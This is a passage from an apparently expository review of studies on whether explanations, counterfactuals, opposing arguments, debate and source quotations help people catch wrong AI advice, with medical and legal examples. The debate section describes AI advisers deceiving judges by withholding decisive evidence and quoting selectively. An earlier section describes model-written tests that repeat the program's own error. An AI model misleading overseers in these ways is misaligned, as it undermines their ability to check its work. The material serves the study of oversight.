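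| Group | Additional wrong outputs rejected with counterfactuals | Additional right outputs rejected with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31 points) | 6 of 21 (29 points) |
| Laypeople | 28 of 50 (56 points) | 4 of 30 (13 points) |
| Everyone | 39 of 85 (46 points) | 10 of 51 (20 points) |

The gain in error detection was therefore much larger than 21%, but therapists also rejected more correct outputs, which the abstract doesn't mention. Their rejection rate rose by about 30 percentage points for right and wrong outputs alike, which looks like general wariness. Laypeople seem to have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

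The AI was wrong in 62.5% of these cases. If the same changes held at other error rates, the extra false rejections would outnumber the extra errors caught whenever the AI was wrong less than about 30% of the time. If 100 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, people would catch about 46 more errors but reject about 176 more correct scores. The movement-scoring model did much better in ordinary testing than on the selected cases, so its normal error rate was probably below 30%.

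The size of the effect is also open to doubt. Lee and Chew measured how much people's performance fell after they saw a wrong output, using the F1-score, a measure of accuracy on a scale up to 100. Laypeople's scores fell by 18.0 points with the influential measurements alone and by 14.0 points with counterfactuals added. Therapists' scores fell by 8.6 and 2.8 points. These differences of about 4 and 6 points are hard to reconcile with the differences of 56 and 31 points in how often people rejected wrong outputs. Perhaps, before seeing any explanation, people already disagreed with the AI more often on the cases that were later shown with counterfactuals.

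Wrong outputs made people's scores worse with either version. Counterfactuals at best limited the damage.

Lee and Chew think that counterfactuals work by making people review the AI's output more analytically. People did spend longer on each decision, an average of 75 seconds compared with 57, and their self-reported trust fell from about 74 to 45 out of 100. Counterfactuals could have these effects without containing any evidence about the patient, which fits Guo and colleagues' argument that an explanation can help by prompting people to look again at what they already have. If so, a plain reminder to rewatch the video might work just as well, but no group in the experiment received one.

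### Larger comparisons

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared counterfactuals, similar past cases, two kinds of feature attribution and no explanation. Their experiment was far larger than Lee and Chew's, with 782 people predicting whether defendants would reoffend within two years and 561 predicting whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. Each person made 32 predictions, first alone and then with the model's prediction. Wang and Yin measured overtrust (accepting wrong advice) and undertrust (rejecting right advice) separately.

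Their main conclusion is that explanations had very different effects depending on how much people knew about the task. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. The blood-alcohol example suggests why knowledge should matter especially for counterfactuals. Someone who knows how weight affects blood alcohol can spot a counterfactual that gets the effect backwards, but most people don't know how altitude should affect the chance of finding spruce.

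People who say they understand an AI better are not necessarily better at catching its errors. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Some users saw a rule explaining why the app had recommended one dose and not another. They said they understood the app better than users without explanations did, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

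### Predicting the model

Many experiments on counterfactuals measure only whether people can predict what a model will do. Someone could predict a model perfectly and still accept all its mistakes, so these results are weak evidence about whether counterfactuals help people catch wrong advice.

In their own experiment of this type, Warren, Keane and Byrne showed 127 people the decisions of a simulated app that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. One group saw counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another saw causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A third saw only the decisions. After 40 cases with feedback, all three groups predicted the app's decisions on 40 new cases without any explanations.

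| What people saw during training | Correct predictions, both phases combined |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 63.6% |
| Causal explanations | 61.4% |
| Decision only | 59.0% |

People who saw counterfactuals predicted the app's decisions significantly better than people who saw only the decision (*p* = 0.003). They did not predict significantly better than people who saw causal explanations, yet they trusted the app more, which could have done harm if the app had been unreliable. The researchers treated the app's output as the correct answer throughout, so participants never had a wrong decision to catch.

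*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single alternative value, with interval counterfactuals, which give a range. It measured reliance from people's behavior rather than their stated trust. Only the interval version significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation. The study did not separate reliance on right advice from reliance on wrong advice, so some of that increase may have been overreliance.

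### Tests for AI-written code

When a language model writes a program, the user can test it directly by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what the program should produce. On the cost-benefit account, this should help users catch errors when running a test takes much less effort than reading the code. That is an inference from maze tasks, and programmers judging real code may behave differently.

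Suppose a hospital asks a language model for a program that applies the apixaban dosing criteria. The program should return 2.5 mg for patients who meet at least two of the three criteria and 5 mg for everyone else. The model makes one mistake: it counts the age criterion only for patients older than 80, although the label also includes 80-year-olds. A pharmacist runs three tests, using doses she worked out from the label.

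| Test patient | Correct dose | Program's dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 years, 58 kg, creatinine 1.7 | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg | Pass |
| 70 years, 80 kg, creatinine 1.0 | 5 mg | 5 mg | Pass |
| 80 years, 58 kg, creatinine 1.0 | 2.5 mg | 5 mg | Fail |

The third test exposes the error, and she doesn't need to read any code. If she had stopped after the second test, the program would have looked correct.

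A passed test shows only that the program gave the expected result for that input. Suppose each of the three characteristics can be just below, exactly on or just above its threshold, which gives 27 combinations. The mistake changes the dose in only four of them, where the patient is exactly 80 and meets exactly one other criterion. Ten different tests picked at random from the 27 would all pass about 14% of the time. Real patients would reveal the mistake even less often, because few of them are exactly 80. If the mistake affected 1% of patients, 100 randomly chosen records would all pass about 37% of the time.

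A failed test is stronger evidence. If the expected result is correct, the failure proves that the program is wrong, just as a card can refute a hypothesis in Laughlin's game.

When the model writes both the program and its tests, the expected results can contain the same mistake as the program. If the model has misread the age criterion, it may write 5 mg as the expected dose for the 80-year-old in the third test. The program then returns 5 mg, the test passes, and a user who sees only the passing result can't detect the mistake. Such a test fails the independence condition, as does a quotation that the model typed from memory.

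Even a complete set of correct tests covers only the requirements somebody thought of. A program could apply all three criteria correctly, pass every test and still recommend too high a dose for a patient who takes ketoconazole.

Writing good tests takes effort. Letting the model write them saves that effort, but the tests are then no longer independent of the model. As a compromise, the model can propose patients near the thresholds, such as the 80-year-old who weighs 58 kg, because these suggestions can be useful even if the model is unreliable. The pharmacist then looks up the correct dose for each patient before she sees the program's answer. For the 80-year-old, she would have to check how the label treats an age of exactly 80, which the program got wrong.

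## Does showing the case for and against an answer help?

Opposing arguments can help people resist wrong advice, but results vary across experiments. In one, people who saw arguments for and against each option chose correctly 74% of the time when the AI's output was misleading, compared with 46% for people who saw one recommendation and a reason for it. In another, the same approach did not help. People also found the truth more often when two advisers argued against each other than when one argued alone, but those advisers could support their claims with quotations that a program had checked.

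### Three designs

Researchers have tested three main ways of presenting the case against an answer. The table illustrates each with the 82-year-old patient who needs 2.5 mg of apixaban.

| Design | What the doctor sees | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| One model argues both sides | Advice to give 5 mg, with reasons for it and reasons why it might be wrong | Nothing, unless the model cites the label |
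| Evaluative AI | Points for and against 5 mg, points for and against 2.5 mg, and no recommendation | Whatever sources or facts the points refer to |
| Debate | One adviser arguing for 5 mg and another for 2.5 mg, each answering the other | Quotations from the label, if a program verifies them |

None of these designs guarantees checkable evidence. If a model writes that the patient's age might call for a lower dose, the doctor has a reason to read the label but nothing that settles the question. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations and Si and colleagues' arguments for and against a claim were both of this kind, and a language model wrote both. But all of these designs tell the user something about the alternatives, which the law-school and bird experiments suggested helps.

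Miller proposed evaluative AI in 2023. Kornowicz (2024) explains in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* that Miller thought recommendations don't fit the way people make decisions, which is to narrow the options by intuition and then look for points for and against those that remain. An evaluative system should therefore pick out the most likely options, offer evidence on each and let the user decide what to look at. Miller intended evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions.

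### Choosing the right law

The best result for evaluative AI comes from a legal task. EU law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and a report must explain why the content is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) showed 450 people in Germany an imitation social media feed with 12 posts, two of which broke German law. Participants had to choose the right legal provision from a list modelled on Facebook's reporting form.

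A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one provision highlighted, with a short reason. The rest, the evaluative group, saw arguments for and against the candidate provisions, with none highlighted. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, it gave the evaluative group the strongest supporting arguments for the wrong provision and played down the others.

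| Result | One recommendation with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision chosen when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision chosen when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, 42 more people out of 150 chose correctly with the arguments than without them. When it was right, seven fewer did, though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.192). If both differences are real, the arguments improve overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than one time in seven. If the AI were wrong about 50 of 1,000 posts, people with the arguments would get 14 more of those 50 right but about 44 more of the other 950 wrong.

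The benefit depended on the kind of mistake. Incitement to hatred, for example, could be mislabelled as incitement to crime (a near miss), as an insult (too broad) or as data forgery (irrelevant). Sekwenz and colleagues estimate that the arguments multiplied the odds of a right choice by about 11 for near misses. Their other estimates imply a factor of about 4 for labels that were too broad and about 0.8, meaning no benefit, for irrelevant ones. The paper nevertheless says that the advantage appeared with all three. The pattern makes sense, because most people can reject data forgery as a description of hate speech without help but need a comparison to separate two similar crimes.

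The experiment can't show that the arguments caused the gain. One group saw a wrong provision highlighted and the other did not, so removing the recommendation may have helped as much as adding the arguments. Comparing both groups with the group that had no AI could help show whether the arguments improved people's choices or just did less harm than a wrong recommendation, but the paper's tests of accuracy compare only the two AI designs.

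Two trained raters scored the explanations in people's reports on coverage of the legal elements, depth and overall quality, and found no reliable difference between the three groups. People who chose the right provision more often were apparently no better at explaining why it applied.

### Estimating incomes without a recommendation

Kornowicz tested evaluative AI with 375 people, also in Germany, and found no benefit. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people, such as their age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. The AI was a simple statistical model that was correct for 15 of the 20 people in the pool.

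The experiment scored the estimates with the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the estimated probability, *o* is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 if not, and *N* is the number of estimates. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25, and the model itself scored 0.178.

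| What participants saw | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.154). The published figures are compatible with this group scoring anywhere from about 0.01 better to about 0.07 worse than people with no AI, so a large benefit is unlikely. The study reports only overall performance, so it doesn't show how people did on the cases the model got wrong.

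Many participants made little use of the evidence. The points in favour and the points against were behind separate buttons, and only 57 of the 91 participants opened both for all four people. Most of those who clicked opened the second side within seconds of the first. When participants later described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the person, while the evaluative group mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suggests that people with AI support may have left some of the thinking to the system.

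A more basic problem is that the "evidence" was feature attribution. The system listed the facts that had raised the model's estimate as points in favour and those that had lowered it as points against. Participants could therefore see how the model had weighed the facts, but not whether it was right.

An earlier experiment by Le and colleagues (2024) was more encouraging, according to Kornowicz. Participants classified house prices as low, medium or high from six features. They made better decisions when shown evidence for each option than when given a recommendation, and took no longer. Both experiments used bar charts, so the kind of evidence probably doesn't explain the different results. But participants in the earlier experiment made 12 decisions instead of four, and saw some of the evidence without having to click. The extra practice may have taught them to read the charts, or people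 may use what is already on the screen, as they seemed to do with source documents.

### Counter-explanations for people who trust the AI too much

A counter-explanation gives reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested whether counter-explanations work better if the system shows them only to people likely to need them. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients from their symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

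Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when their trust was lower, counting only cases where their first answer differed from the AI's. In the next experiment, when people's trust rose above 8, they saw one or two reasons, written by GPT-4o, why the AI's answer might be wrong. Overreliance at these moments fell by 10% to 23%, depending on the task, and accuracy rose significantly.

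Showing the counter-explanations every time helped less. With a version of the AI that overstated its confidence, people with high trust did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may stop reading counter-explanations closely when they always appear.

The counter-explanations appeared with both right and wrong answers, so their presence didn't indicate an error. They might have worked mainly by making trusting people more cautious. The researchers report that the total of overreliance and false rejection also fell, but this can happen without better judgment if people merely stop leaning towards acceptance. In the earlier example, when the user loses that lean and *d′* stays the same, the total falls from 60 points to about 52.

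A further experiment supports this reading. Instead of giving reasons, the system made people with high trust wait ten seconds before they could decide. This also reduced overreliance and improved their accuracy, although the researchers tested it only on science questions. The pause may have made people reconsider what they already knew, since it gave them nothing new to check and 67% of their answers were right without any help.

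Either method requires a measure of how much the user trusts the system. Participants reported their trust after every problem, which few people would do in ordinary use. The researchers tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough.

### Two advisers and a judge

The debate experiments come from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The proposal works only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues reported early tests with human debaters, in which neither one nor two turns of debate helped people answer hard reading comprehension questions.

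Two later studies got better results with similar questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used 19 people as debaters and judges, most of them from New York University's debate team. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and 21 people as judges. Both studies asked questions about science fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Only the advisers could read the story. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

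| Study and advisers | Judge right with two opposed advisers | Judge right with one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, people | 84% | 74% |
| 2023, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| 2024, GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |

Judges in the 2024 study were therefore wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of sessions with one adviser. People with no adviser got 60% right. The differences in the first and third rows are statistically significant, but the small difference with GPT-4 is not. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at both arguing and deceiving. The 2023 study also added the single-adviser sessions months after the debates had begun, with a partly different group of people.

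With human advisers, the advantage of debate came from sessions where the single adviser was wrong. Wrong advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those sessions. The overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted about 88% of the right answers. Judges were right in 84% of debates, which is about 24 points better than with a wrong adviser and 4 points worse than with a right one. If judges kept behaving this way, debate would be the better choice only when the single adviser was wrong more than about one time in seven, the same threshold as in the legal experiment. In both cases, an advocate for the wrong answer sometimes talks people out of the right one.

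When GPT-4 argued alone, judges rejected 87% of its wrong answers but accepted only 74% of its right ones. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate when this was done for both debaters, but less accurate when it was done for a single adviser. These judges were language models, so the result is only indirect evidence about people. It suggests that making a written reason more persuasive is especially risky when nobody argues against it.

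Debate did not stop judges from being overconfident. The 2023 study scored each judge by

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Someone who stops at once and says 50% scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 with a single human adviser. In the second case they would have scored better by not listening at all, even though they were right 74% of the time, because the formula heavily penalises confident mistakes. In the debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were still wrong 12% of the time.

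Judges' confidence can still help to decide which answers need another check. In the 2024 study's debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

### What a verified quotation proves

In both studies, a program compared each quotation with the story, and the judge saw exact matches marked as genuine. In the 2024 study, other quotations got a different mark, and judges were told to trust only the verified ones.

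This solves the problem of invented quotations, because the judge relies on the program rather than the adviser. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where advisers can provide verified evidence. Without it, an adviser defending a wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not tell.

A match proves only that the quoted words are in the text. They may be a character's lie, or the next sentence may reverse their meaning. A reader with the document could check the surrounding text, but these judges saw only what the advisers chose to quote, which was about 3.5% of the story in the 2023 debates between people.

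Michael and colleagues classified the causes of every wrong judgment in the sessions with human advisers. One judgment could have several causes. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Cause of the mistake | One adviser (25 mistakes) | Two advisers (24 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser | 13 | 0 |
| Honest adviser left out important evidence | 5 | 11 |
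| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest adviser | 5 | 9 |
| Intuition misled the judge | 6 | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 2 | 6 |

With one adviser, just over half of the mistakes happened because the adviser withheld the passage that would have decided the question. The judge could ask for it, but had to guess that it existed. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the passage. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their judges' mistakes. With one adviser, the most common problem was that the judge failed to get key quotations from an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. In debates, the most common problem was a weak argument from the adviser who was right, usually because of poorly chosen quotations.

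For the patient who takes ketoconazole, one adviser might support 5 mg of apixaban by quoting only the label's three criteria. An opponent can help by quoting the sentence about ketoconazole, which lets the doctor see that 2.5 mg is right. If the opponent overlooks that sentence, nothing in the exchange alerts the doctor to the error, and she may feel more confident because the advice has survived a challenge.

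An opponent can quote selectively too. Suppose another patient weighs 58 kg but meets neither of the other criteria and takes no other drugs, so 5 mg is correct. The opponent quotes the label's words about patients of 60 kg or less but leaves out that the lower dose requires two of the three criteria. The first adviser can answer by quoting the missing words, but only if the doctor waits for the reply. Six of the 24 mistakes in the human debates happened when the judge stopped after one round, before either adviser could respond to the other.

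Every debate in these experiments also had an adviser defending the right answer. In practice, both options could be wrong. A debate between 5 mg and 10 mg would give this doctor plenty of genuine quotations, but the dose her patient on ketoconazole needs might never come up.

### Opposition, quotations or extra time

Longer discussions and more quotations do not explain the gains from debate. In the 2023 study, debates between people averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for sessions with a single human adviser, and contained only 61% as much quoted text. The 2024 study set the same 900-word limit for debates and single-adviser sessions. Human judges were equally accurate whether they took part in the debate or only read it afterwards, so questioning the advisers made no difference either.

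Adding an opponent gives the judge counterarguments, but it also changes which quotations the judge sees. A wrong adviser working alone chooses every quotation, while in a debate an opponent with a reason to reveal the truth can choose half of them. Comparing debates with single advisers therefore can't show which change matters more.

The GPT-4 debates were no better than a single GPT-4 adviser. They included little new evidence, with about 127 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 in the debates between people. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used. This suggests that opposing arguments need good evidence to be helpful. But GPT-4 was also worse at responding to its opponent's arguments, so the lack of new quotations may not be the only cause.

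Khan and colleagues had advisers use only quotations, only arguments, or both, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. In both debates and single-adviser sessions, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments seem to have helped the side that was wrong. The researchers still kept them in the sessions with human judges because they considered that format more natural for people to read.

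They also varied the number of rounds from one to six, again with language models as judges. Judges of debates were most accurate after one or two rounds, while judges with a single adviser became more accurate with more rounds. Extra time may therefore matter more when nobody argues the other side, which would fit the finding that a ten-second pause helped people who trusted an AI too much.

The tests that separate quotations from arguments have used only language models as judges, and people may differ from them in important ways. The models sometimes accepted quotations marked as unverified, despite a warning in their instructions. People might also find a set of short quotations hard to follow without an explanation of how they fit together.

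A direct test would give human judges the same questions and reading time, and vary the number of advisers and whether the advisers could use verified quotations. Another group should see verified quotations for both answers without any arguments. If this group did as well as the judges of full debates, the benefit would come from seeing evidence on both sides, not from the arguing. The doctor would then need only the label's passages on each dose. This is close to what Miller proposed, but with sources instead of the bar charts that Kornowicz's participants saw.

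## Can clinicians check the basis of AI advice?

In the United States, software that advises health professionals must meet several conditions to avoid regulation as a medical device. One is that its developer intends the software to let professionals review the basis of its advice for themselves. Experiments provide little evidence that clinicians catch wrong advice by reviewing its basis. In a study of skin disease, physicians' accuracy hardly fell when the AI was wrong, but it could not have fallen far because they were so rarely right on their own.

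### What the law asks for

Congress created the exemption in 2016. Software has to meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records, test results and guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision instead of replacing or directing it.
- Its developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis of its recommendations independently, and not to rely primarily on them.

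The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. It replaced a 6 January version, removing references to time-critical decisions from two pages. The guidance is not binding. Software that fails the fourth criterion remains a device under FDA oversight, but failing does not make it illegal.

The fourth criterion concerns developers' intent rather than clinicians' actual performance. The FDA says that some developers may need to run usability tests, but it doesn't set a rate at which clinicians must detect errors.

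### Which information would expose a wrong dose

The FDA recommends that developers supply information about the algorithm, the patient and the clinical evidence. These three kinds of information differ greatly in how much they would help the doctor whose 82-year-old patient needs 2.5 mg of apixaban.

| What the FDA asks developers to show | What it describes | Could it expose the wrong dose? |
|---|---|---|
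| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | The algorithm | Only if this patient falls outside the intended group |
| How the developer built and tested the algorithm, with what data and results | The algorithm | No |
| Which inputs the software needs | The algorithm | Not here, but a list without "other drugs" would warn a doctor whose patient takes ketoconazole |
| This patient's values, and any that are missing or unexpected | The patient | Only if the software misread a value or the doctor knows the rule |
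| The guidelines, drug labels or studies behind the advice | The evidence | Yes, if the doctor opens the right passage |
| How the patient's values match the criteria in those sources | The patient and the evidence | Yes, within seconds, if the match is correct or the doctor checks it |

Suppose the developer reports that 95% of the recommended doses were right in a validation study. The doctor learns that about one dose in 20 is wrong, but not whether this one is. Showing her the patient's values would not help either, because the model read all three correctly and then misapplied the rule.

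Some of the FDA's examples come close to the ideal. A tool that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease passes if it names the guidelines, describes how the patient matches their criteria and reports which expected data were missing. For alerts about drug interactions, the FDA suggests a direct link to a current source, such as the official label. A tool that ranks treatments for depression fails because it doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient.

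Another example is less helpful for catching errors. A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because it doesn't show the clinician which variables most influenced its recommendation. A developer could fill that gap with feature attribution, but in the apixaban case that would describe the model and give hardly any information about the dose.

Relevant evidence is also hard to find quickly in full studies. Five reports of 4,000 words each would take about 83 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The FDA advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant information first.

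### Advice that cannot wait

The FDA believes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA therefore considers an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to be a device. A tool that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event may fall outside device rules, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

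The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. This bias can make people follow wrong advice, or fail to act because nothing prompted them. The FDA holds that the bias grows when people must act urgently. The law firm Cooley calls this claim controversial in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, because physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and the FDA cites only one paper, from 2004.

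Time pressure probably matters, although one old paper is weak evidence for it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on factual questions, people who opened a source spent about a minute longer on the question. A doctor treating a collapsed patient may not have that minute, unlike one planning next month's treatment.

Still, urgency is an imperfect guide to whether a clinician can check advice. A more accurate test is whether the check fits into the time available. Comparing three numbers with three thresholds takes seconds, so a doctor could do it even in a hurry. Choosing between cancer drugs may not be urgent, but reading the trials behind a ranking could take longer than a doctor has for any patient that day.

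### Skin disease: laypeople and physicians

Most experiments with clinicians use medical images. Software that analyses images fails the first criterion, however good its explanations are, so these experiments show how clinicians respond to AI advice but do not test the kind of software the exemption covers.

The most detailed results come from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

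The researchers asked 623 laypeople to judge whether skin marks were melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, of which the AI classified ten correctly. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, some saw similar images with the same label as the prediction, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, an early model that could interpret images.

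| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

There were only two possible answers, so people who were less accurate when the AI was wrong also caught fewer of its errors. The written explanation reduced error detection the most, and detection was significantly lower than with the prediction alone (*p* = 0.035). It also raised overall accuracy the most, by 7.7 points, because the AI was usually right. At these rates, adding written explanations would raise laypeople's accuracy unless the AI was wrong more than about 42% of the time.

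The explanations mostly applied real criteria to faint or ambiguous features, and rarely contained anything invented. In explaining why it had called one harmless mole melanoma, the AI claimed, among other things, that one half did not match the other. A layperson can see some asymmetry in the mole but doesn't know how much is a warning sign. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound more confident.

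### Were the physicians resilient?

The same researchers gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. The physicians saw images of skin diseases and typed up to three diagnoses, with the most likely first. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. On their own, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases.

Written explanations did not significantly change how much the AI improved physicians' accuracy. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation (*p* = 0.268 for the difference). Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same two figures from the published version.

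When the AI was wrong, its advice changed the physicians' accuracy by no more than about 2 points, whatever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the errors. MIT's news office went further, stating in the summary of *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) that clinicians caught AI errors.

The accuracy figures don't establish either claim. If the cases the AI got wrong were as hard as the others, physicians' accuracy on them could have fallen by at most 11.5 points, even if every physician had followed the AI. Laypeople's accuracy fell by almost twice that. When a task has hundreds of possible answers, accuracy also misses some overreliance. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but her accuracy on that case stays at zero.

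The physicians seem to have been generally cautious about the AI's advice. With its help, they put the right diagnosis first in about 33% of cases, so they put at most about 42% of the AI's correct diagnoses first. The right diagnosis was among their three answers in about 60% of cases, which suggests that they often listed the AI's answer below their own. Ranking advice lower is reasonable when one can't verify it, but it doesn't mean they recognised which advice was wrong.

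Written explanations had one apparent benefit for physicians, whose confidence was more closely correlated with their accuracy when they had these explanations than when they had no AI (0.494 versus 0.084, *p* = 0.018). If physicians are less sure when they are wrong, they can ask a dermatologist about the doubtful cases.

However, the correlation probably compares physicians with each other. On average, only about 38 physicians saw each type of explanation, and the published *p*-value of 0.010 for the correlation of 0.494 would be far smaller if it were based on hundreds of separate diagnoses. If the correlation does compare physicians, it means the more accurate physicians were also more confident. It doesn't show that individual physicians doubted their wrong answers more than their right ones.

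### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

A study of specialists found a larger benefit from written reasons. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. One of these formats, the short answer, averaged 63 words and often restated parts of the case.

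| Format | GPT-4's first answer right | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with reasons | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons for one diagnosis | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists given step-by-step reasons were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points better than those without AI and 7.2 points better than those given the short answer.

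Step-by-step reasons did not help radiologists catch GPT-4's errors any better than a short answer did, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons help physicians identify and correct them. Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasons, which is within the range for the short answer. The gain in accuracy seems to come from radiologists following more of the right advice, and from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its steps.

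To try to separate these causes, the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, and the step-by-step group still did better than the short-answer group (*p* = 0.016). But the advantage was no longer significant when they analyzed only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this restriction excludes the cases where AI support mattered most.

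The result for the ranked lists is surprising, because seeing alternatives had helped people with law-school questions and birds. The wrong answers came from different patients in each group (seven of the 20 cases for the lists, five for the short answers and four for the step-by-step reasons), so the errors in the lists may have been harder to spot. The lists also included reasons why one diagnosis fitted best and the others were less likely, so readers saw a case for one answer instead of being left to compare the diagnoses themselves.

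A list can also omit the right answer, as it did for four of the 20 patients. One was a 59-year-old woman with melanoma of the eye. She had a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and many masses in her liver. GPT-4's list of five diseases put a different cancer first and left out melanoma. The step-by-step version reached the right diagnosis by reasoning that her long blindness pointed to an old disease of the eye. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

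### Highlights on X-rays

Radiologists can check a highlighted region by looking at it, so highlights might help them more than they help laypeople. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared explanations that highlighted a region of the image with explanations that showed similar images from earlier patients. Their 220 physicians included 132 radiologists, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* reports that each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant about as accurate as an expert.

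In Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, co-author Paul Yi says that both radiologists and other physicians tended to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly when it came with highlights, whether or not the diagnosis was right. Prinster and colleagues report that the type of explanation also affected the physicians' diagnoses, even when they were unaware of it.

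A radiologist can agree with an AI quickly without overrelying on it, since she may need only a moment to confirm an obvious shadow. But a highlight on the left lung gives her no reason to look for a tumour in the right one. If she agrees sooner, she may spend less time on the rest of the X-ray.

Two other experiments found that explanations made specialists more accurate. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those given explanations had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on images with and without lesions) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those without explanations (*p* = 0.010). Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain came from the images without lesions. The averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of these with explanations and 68% without.

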